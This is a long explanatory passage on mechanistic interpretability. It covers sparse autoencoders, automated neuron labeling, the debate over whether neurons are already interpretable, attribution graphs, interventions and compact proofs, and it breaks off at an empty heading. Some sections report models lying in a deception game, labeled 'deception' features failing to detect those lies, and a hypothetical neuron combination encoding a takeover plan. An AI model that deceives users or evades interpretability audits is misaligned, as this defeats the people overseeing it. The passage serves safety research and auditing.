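To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run many inputs through the network, pick out those that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Sometimes the inputs share nothing obvious. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known example, a neuron in Google's 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. When this neuron is active, an auditor cannot tell from it alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

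The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as its own direction, and these directions overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying this by each direction and adding up, as in the contracts example, gives a reading of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. If the next layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the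 network finds the right two concepts but at half their strength. This packing works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts because any one text is about very few things.

The neurons in this layer are hard to interpret one at a time, because the first reacts to all three features and the second goes up for B and down for C. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. When they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features often occurred together. If each feature was rare, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They designed these networks to bring out the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much superposition there is in a real language model.

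### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap in this way, the natural response is to unpack them before trying to read anything. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation h as a list of feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

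f = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b

The first line, the encoder, subtracts b from h, where b is a list of constants that represents a typical activation. W_e is a table with one row per feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in h. Each row acts like a probe that gives its feature a score, and b_e shifts that score up or down. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The second line is the decoder, where each column of W_d is the direction for one feature. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature, adds the results together and adds b back to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h.

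Training adjusts all of these numbers, over a very large number of activations, to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, so training favors reconstructing each activation from a few features. λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers must also limit the length of the columns of W_d, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature strengths tiny and the columns long.

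In the example with three concepts, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions exactly, with b and b_e at zero, and receives the activation (2, 0). The scores are 2, −1 and −1, so f is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. But the penalty favors a slightly lower strength for A. If the autoencoder assigns A strength x, the loss is (2 − x)² + λx, which is smallest at x = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, x is 1.8 instead of 2. Later designs reduce this bias, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using the penalty.

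The early results looked very good. A human rater scored how interpretable each neuron and feature was, on a scale up to 14. The small model's median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

People choose the layer, the text, λ and the number of features, and these choices affect which features come out, though no one picks the features themselves. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary often splits a feature from a smaller one into several narrower ones, so a network has no single correct list of features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model this way reported different results. The reconstruction is also never exact, and the part of the activation that the features miss gets no name.

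### Writing a label and scoring it

After training, a feature is identified only by a row number. To give it a meaning, someone collects the inputs that activate it most, writes a short description of what they have in common, and checks whether the description predicts the feature's value on other text. The same procedure works for neurons.

People can label units well, but only a small number of them. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a tiny language model by current standards, yet it has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes each, labeling them would take one person 25,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. So in 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to do the labeling, and reported the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

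GPT-4 first reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's value at each token, and writes a description. Then, seeing only the description and some text, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's value at each token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real values, so a perfect prediction scores 1. This is a real check because GPT-4 can't influence the neuron's real values when it writes the description or makes the predictions.

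But the score depends mostly on predicting the strongest responses correctly, and little on the weak ones. Suppose a neuron's real values on four tokens are 10, 0, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 uses the description to predict 8, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, even though the description leaves out whatever made the neuron respond to the fourth token.

Even so, the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI noted that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its description to fit the neuron's values on them. More capable models wrote better descriptions on average, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons stand for concepts that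 people have no words for, which a short English description would capture poorly.

The top examples for one neuron published with *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fit more than one label. The neuron is active on 0.12% of tokens, 2,962 times in all. Its three strongest responses, all in children's stories, are to "good" or "great" in phrases about a good laugh, a great day at the park and a great cushion. A reader might label it "words of praise". But in all three excerpts the word follows "had a", so "praise after 'had a'" fits equally well. The neuron's input weights are evidence for the first label, because the words they match most closely include "Good", "Thank" and "Excellent". Three of the 2,962 responses can't settle which label is right, but testing the neuron on new text containing "a good dog" or "the soup was great" could.

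Labeling has become much cheaper since 2023. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another of Meta's open models. A fine-tuned model with only eight billion parameters can write such descriptions. The team reports quality similar to a human expert's "on automated metrics", but a description can score well on such a metric and still give a person the wrong idea of what the neuron is for.

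### How labels go wrong

One cause of error is the text the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a quite different one in another. Each collection covers only a small part of the possible English sentences, so a neuron that responds in a complicated pattern may look simple within it. This matters for safety because a label made from ordinary web text describes what the neuron does on that text, which rarely contains the situations auditors care about most.

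*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on no other text. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons gave little or no evidence that they carried the concepts named in their labels.

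A label can have both a high score and a high error rate because the two are measured on different examples. Suppose a neuron responds only to the months of spring and its label is "names of months". If the scoring text consists mostly of excerpts that activate the neuron, plus random text in which months seldom appear, the label predicts the neuron's values almost perfectly. If the tester instead writes examples that fit the label, they will include months such as October and January, and the label will wrongly predict that the neuron responds to them.

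Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and automated scoring rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those of trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so the features' labels could not describe anything it had learned, though they may have described the text accurately. A recurring word produces similar activations even in a random network, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to that word, and a labeler can easily name it. In a January 2026 revision, the researchers accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but warn that the usual average scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has found them. They recommend routinely testing interpretability methods against random networks.

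Labels that sound relevant to safety deserve extra suspicion. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" also responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and to some text with no logical connection to the idea. Such imprecision does little harm in a feature about God, but it would be a serious problem if an auditor were relying on a feature named "deception" to detect deception.

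*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw et al., 2025) used a game in which lying helped a model to win, and models from every family tested lied. The features that automated labelers had named as deceptive rarely activated during the lies. Yet in a separate test based on insider trading, feature activations taken together, without any labels, separated deceptive responses from compliant ones. If this preliminary result holds up, the information was present in the activations, but the labels pointed to the wrong features.

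This is probably because labelers work from excerpts. A feature that responds to novels about swindlers and news reports about fraud will get the label "deception", and that label will predict the feature's activations well. But the label describes what the text is about, while the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues raised the same doubt about probes trained on text that mentions lying.

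In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Smith and Nanda tested whether sparse autoencoder features detect harmful user requests better than raw activations, as some researchers had hoped. A linear probe on the activations did very well, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. Probes that used the features did clearly worse on those new kinds, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority as a result. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary, also cites AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering concepts, where sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. Features may still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for, which a probe can't do. But a researcher who explores this way has no labeled examples for checking a feature's name.

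### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the belief that neurons themselves are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that this belief, which he helped to spread, was a mistake. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's labeling project, and he now works at Goodfire, which is to analyze model internals for OpenAI.

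Cammarata's main example is the neuron that responded to cats and cars. He looked again at the old grid of images for one thing they might all show, and found a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the nose of a bullet train, and reports that Cammarata saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

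"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it predicts more. Nobody working from the old label would have expected the corner of a pool table to activate the neuron, and anyone can test the new one by showing the network more pointed and round objects. Later layers may still use the neuron mainly as evidence for cats and cars, and examples alone can't settle whether they do.

InceptionV1 did not change between 2020 and 2026, so researchers who called the neuron a jumble were partly describing their own failure to find the right word. Cammarata makes the same point in a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, saying that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". If so, saying that a neuron has one meaning is also partly a claim about the observer. A reader who expects every neuron to have one meaning will look harder for it, and may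 accept one that fits less well.

Cammarata also has evidence that depends less on rereading. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated things in the same neuron. He made ordinary improvements to the InceptionV1 architecture, then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks used coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has neurons for particular kinds. He also reports that, with the same network size and training data, the improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. He still decided what counted as easy to interpret, but other researchers can check the pattern across sizes.

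### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata recalls that the 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of language model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for another counts as two poles with one job each.

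As thezvi points out, this is not a like-for-like rise. The model, the unit and the standard of success all differ between the two figures. The fairer comparison is with GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% comes from the people and models reading the neurons and the standard they applied. The two percentages don't show how much of the difference comes from better reading and how much from an easier standard.

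Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He considers these related meanings of one neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. The disagreement is hard to resolve by argument because almost any two things are related somehow, so a rule that allows related meanings needs a limit on how distant the relation can be.

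Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on, among other things, where the reader sets the threshold for weak activations and what the reader counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Looking only at strong activations, he puts the share closer to 97%, though from small samples. He thinks the exact figure matters little and the important question is why things share a neuron.

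Some of his readings are easy for anyone to confirm. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to apparent gibberish in web addresses, and he suspected he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the gibberish was encoded text that decoded to "pr" words, and the Bengali, once translated, also led back to "pr". It is harder to confirm his description of another neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That description may be exactly right, or it may be a story fitted to a few dozen excerpts. The way to test such a description is to use it to predict the neuron's values on new text, a method OpenAI used in 2023.

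Some evidence suggests that automated labelers do not find meaning everywhere. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a language model trained mainly on Tamil, used eight Claude agents to label 120 neurons from each model it compared, without telling them which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, the agents saw the 12 passages with the strongest positive activations and the six with the most negative. The test also included 96 fake neurons, whose passages came from many different real ones, and the agents found a function in none of them. So the agents did not simply invent a function for any set of passages. This is weaker evidence about how they would label a neuron with one dominant meaning and a few stray ones, the case Cammarata and Nanda disagree about. A fairer control for that dispute would combine the passages of just two neurons.

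### How much a named neuron explains

Some called the essay a major moment in scientific history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions, including that of Chris Potts of Stanford, one of Huang's co-authors in 2023, who considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI staff. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far.

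Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. This and Cammarata's 90% figure can both be true, because Cammarata was estimating how many neurons someone can name, and Hilton how much of what the network does with them anyone can explain. Similarly, a person can know what nearly every word in a foreign-language dictionary means and still be unable to follow a conversation in that language.

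Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so there may be less to gain from training a second network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a less favorable result for neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave a more complete account than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and if Cammarata is right that dated architecture caused much of the mess, AlexNet's neurons may be a poor guide to those of current models.

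*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges and colleagues, a companion paper to the essay, followed in November. Its central test, as described in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, set the rest to zero, and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

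The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At five minutes a neuron, a person would need about 23,800 hours to read the neurons involved in predicting a single token, almost as long as it would take to read every neuron in GPT-2 XL. An auditor with a narrow question would not need to read them all, but would need a way to know which ones to skip.

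The same post cautions that neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two such models, the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, and they warn that its router works differently. They also plan a labeling study to test the 90% figure directly.

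The harder objection for safety concerns combinations of neurons. Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Reading either neuron's label would not reveal the plan. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question.

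*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such combinations. It looks for small groups of neurons that a prediction depends on and that can nearly reproduce the prediction with the other neurons in the same layers switched off. In one case, six neurons and four others that are always active were enough to keep the model's output close to the original. The groups it found account for a substantial fraction of prompts, but many prompts remain unexplained. For those, nobody can yet tell whether the search missed a small group or none exists.

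## Circuits, interventions and proofs: checking a reading

A neuron's label describes what activates the neuron, but not how the network uses that activation. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together produce a behavior. A circuit, unlike a label, can also be checked by changing a component's value, which should change the answer if the component contributes to it. Anyone with white-box access can do this.

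### Tracing one answer

The best-known example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence, and the output would be the same either way. To find out which it was, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method detailed in their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

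In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. The team considered individual neurons too polysemantic to trace, so it trained a second network with 30 million features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for them. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts a neuron block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can help predict the output of its own layer and every later one.

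In a smaller research model, the stand-in with the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply exactly what the features miss, and fix the attention patterns to those the original model used. The corrected version gives the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it through different steps.

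The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a Dallas feature has strength 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has weight 0.5, so that it contributes 2. If other nodes contribute 1.5, the Texas feature receives 3.5 in all, and 2 of that came from Dallas. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up, and a computer can calculate every one of them.

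Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It scales the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1, puts their sizes in a matrix A, and computes A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on. This gives each node's total influence on the output, and the algorithm removes the nodes with the least. The default setting cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and lowers the explained share of the behavior by about a fifth. People choose only the cutoff, but it affects both the graph's size and its completeness. For one prompt, a mild cutoff left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no error nodes were involved. The default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

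People do the remaining steps by hand. They read text examples for each surviving feature, label it, and put features that play a similar role into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels, but generally found human ones more reliable. In a prompt about an invented acronym, they merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Researchers have to form a view of what the features do in the prompt before they can group them this way, and the finished diagram reflects that view.

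In the diagram for the Dallas sentence, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The diagram also shows direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, write that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, and each graph explains one token of output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the simplified diagrams are subjective. That success rate is useful to a scientist who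 can pick another prompt, but an auditor who has to explain one particular worrying output can't switch to a different one.

### Automating the reading

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder. They scored each neuron by multiplying its value by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the value rose slightly. To calculate the gradients, they simplified the network's arithmetic so that contributions add up, as in Anthropic's method.

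This procedure found 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas question. The researchers then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that matched the ones Lindsey's team had found in Claude. The match is striking because the two studies used different models and different units. But the researchers chose those 23 neurons, about 9% of the total, knowing what the earlier study had found. They also list as a limitation that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

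The same team then automated the interpretation in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The method describes each neuron by the prompt words that drive it and the possible outputs it raises or lowers, and an algorithm groups neurons with similar profiles. Language models then write and score descriptions of the groups, much as GPT-4 did for single neurons. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the average correlation between predicted and real profiles was 0.774 for the model's descriptions of what drives a group and 0.779 for a human expert's. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The model had 20 attempts at each description and kept the best. A person still sets the number of groups, which was 64 for the state-capitals questions.

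Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, giving a language model the feature descriptions and asking it to sort them into groups. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, their pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. A human check of the other three found that the pipeline had missed the relevant features in two, and that the pruned graph for the third contained none. Sorting a thousand heavily pruned graphs this way costs about $50, while a researcher would need at least a thousand hours.

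In these tests, everyone knew in advance what the intermediate step should be. For arithmetic, where the internal steps are less familiar, Patel and colleagues found their pipeline's labels too coarse to capture the known structure. They also tried a search with no expected answer. The pipeline annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, a second model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers looked at the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. Allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". People still wrote the criteria for what counts as interesting, and the researchers would not have read a graph that did not meet them.

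### Changing a component to see what it does

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because its features belong to the stand-in model. Researchers test it by intervening on the original model in three main ways. Ablation sets a component's value to zero or to its average. Patching replaces the value with the component's value on a different input. Steering multiplies the value or pushes the activation in a chosen direction.

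Lindsey and colleagues pushed each group of features in the Dallas circuit below zero. As expected from the graph, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that lead the model to name a capital. The model then named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer, so this is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step.

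Arora and colleagues found similar effects. When they ablated a group of Dallas and Texas neurons in Llama, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. In their earlier study, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

These experiments can show that a component affects the output even when its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues report such a mislabeling in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one of its features responds to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. From text examples alone, the researchers had interpreted a feature like this as representing a sum ending in 5, because of what followed it in the examples. Suppressing the feature makes the model's answer less exact, as we would expect under either label. Adding 7 and 8 would distinguish the two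 labels, because the sum ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9.

The researchers could settle the matter by recording the feature's value on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of inputs for refusal or deception, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labeling to be harder there. A developer can suppress a behavior using a component without labeling it correctly. But if an auditor concludes that a model has no feature for deceiving its users, that conclusion depends on the labels being right.

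The California swap tests the label better than suppression does, because the label predicts a particular new answer and not just a change. But a successful swap doesn't show exactly what the features represent. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds mainly to text about the state's law and government, and the result would probably be the same whether the group represented Texas in general or Texas as a political unit.

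### How interventions mislead

Sometimes an intervention cannot fail as a test. Anthropic's technique holds part of the network at the altered values, and Lindsey and colleagues point out that the direct effects within this part must agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The test is also easier to pass because it allows so much choice. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and that they changed many features at once.

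An intervention can also work by a route the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) for patching that replaces an activation's value along only one direction. For example, a tiny network could turn an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and compute its output as twice the second number plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number also equals x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

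On x = 1 the network's activation is (1, 0, 1), and on x = 3 it is (3, 0, 3). Patching the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch worked by making the second number nonzero, which never happens in normal use. It did not change the third number, which normally carries x to the output. A researcher who saw this result would naturally but wrongly conclude that the direction carries x to the output.

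Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, on factual recall and on a task about who receives an object in a sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the proposed test for such illusions would also rule out explanations that most researchers consider sound. Makelov and colleagues also described a case where patching a direction worked, in which earlier manual work, separate from the patching experiment, guarded against an illusion by establishing where in the network the information should be.

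The opposite error is to conclude that a component is unimportant because removing it changes nothing. A network often computes the same thing by parallel routes, as with the direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so removing one may leave the answer intact. In the automated study of Llama, most groups had little effect on the top answers when ablated individually. So in a safety audit, if suppressing a feature doesn't change a behavior, that is weak evidence that the feature plays no part in it.

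### What a graph leaves out

Because the method fixes the attention pattern, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which was the only interesting part. The researchers found many such cases where their graphs were essentially useless.

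Error nodes leave another gap, since they feed into other nodes but nobody can interpret them. They are most common on unusual text. When Haiku refused a harmful request in scrambled spelling, the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because strange inputs are among those auditors most want to understand.

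The graphs also include only active features, although the absence of a feature can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people and facts switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but these appear in the graph only if someone already suspects them and adds them. The simplified diagrams leave out still more because the researchers omit steps they consider obvious, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explain.

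### Three tests for a claim

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for higher scientific standards in interpretability, including that claims be falsifiable and reproducible. A claim can also be tested by whether it predicts something not yet observed. An interpretation that passed all three tests would itself be a form of evaluation that could show, for instance, that a model gets the right answer by a faulty method.

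**Falsifiability.** A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. Claims about circuits are fairly falsifiable. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so the interventions could have shown that a group was wrong. In the Llama study, one group failed this test because steering the neurons for the idea of a state did not change the model's top answer. Labels alone are less falsifiable, since a vague label can fit almost any example. A probe is falsifiable where researchers know the right answers, but they mostly don't know them for strategic deception.

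The Dallas circuit has been reproduced unusually well. Different teams have found it in Claude, Llama and Google's Gemma 2, using transcoder features and plain neurons. Shared tools have helped. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organizations. But researchers now expect to find this circuit. Sparse autoencoder features have been less reproducible, differing from team to team.

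Current methods are weakest at prediction. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from exact. When they altered activations in both the real model and its stand-in, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so a person who had studied eleven of the graphs might not recognize the mechanism in the twelfth.

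A safety claim depends most on prediction, since it concerns situations that nobody has tested. Interventions on a few hundred prompts, like behavioral tests on the same number, don't establish how the model will act on others. The interventions show why the model acted as it did on those prompts, but someone still has to argue that the same mechanism operates elsewhere.

### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed how understanding a network can help produce such a proof. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest number in a short list, and then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

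The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the right answers. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, lists. The result is exact and requires no understanding of how the network works. Running every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

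Understanding the mechanism makes the proof shorter. These networks give much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A proof can therefore take each possible largest number and calculate how much the other numbers could interfere in the worst case. If it has to consider only three numbers at a time, it must check 64³, or 262,144, combinations, which is 64 times fewer. For each proof, people supply a general argument that a certain calculation can never overstate a network's accuracy, whatever its weights, and a computer then runs the calculation on the particular network's weights.

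Shorter proofs give looser bounds, because assuming the worst case discards information. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Proof length and bound tightness therefore measure how good an explanation is without relying on whether it sounds plausible to a reader.

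If the researchers misunderstand the network, their calculation may guarantee only 30% accuracy for a network whose real accuracy is 99%. That bound is useless but still true. Human insight helps find the proof, but nobody has to trust that insight to accept the result. Among the methods in this section, compact proofs come closest to avoiding the inspectability problem.

Compact proofs have been hard to scale. In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied them to networks with a single hidden layer that had learned an operation from abstract algebra. Their check ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. As of 2026, published compact proofs seem to be limited to networks of about one layer and tasks that a programmer could write in a few lines. One reason, according to Gross and colleagues, is that any explanation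 leaves a little seemingly random behavior unexplained in each part of the network. The proof has to assume that all of this behavior pushes in the worst direction at once, and the allowances for it compound.

A larger proof would still need a person to state the property to be proved. "The output is the largest number in the list" is a complete specification, and a computer can check any output against it. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of "the model does not deceive its user", and the difficulty of labeling deception for probes suggests this would be hard. Someone would also have to specify which inputs the guarantee covers and how likely each one is, since a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on the rare inputs that matter.

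### Unusual activity without labels

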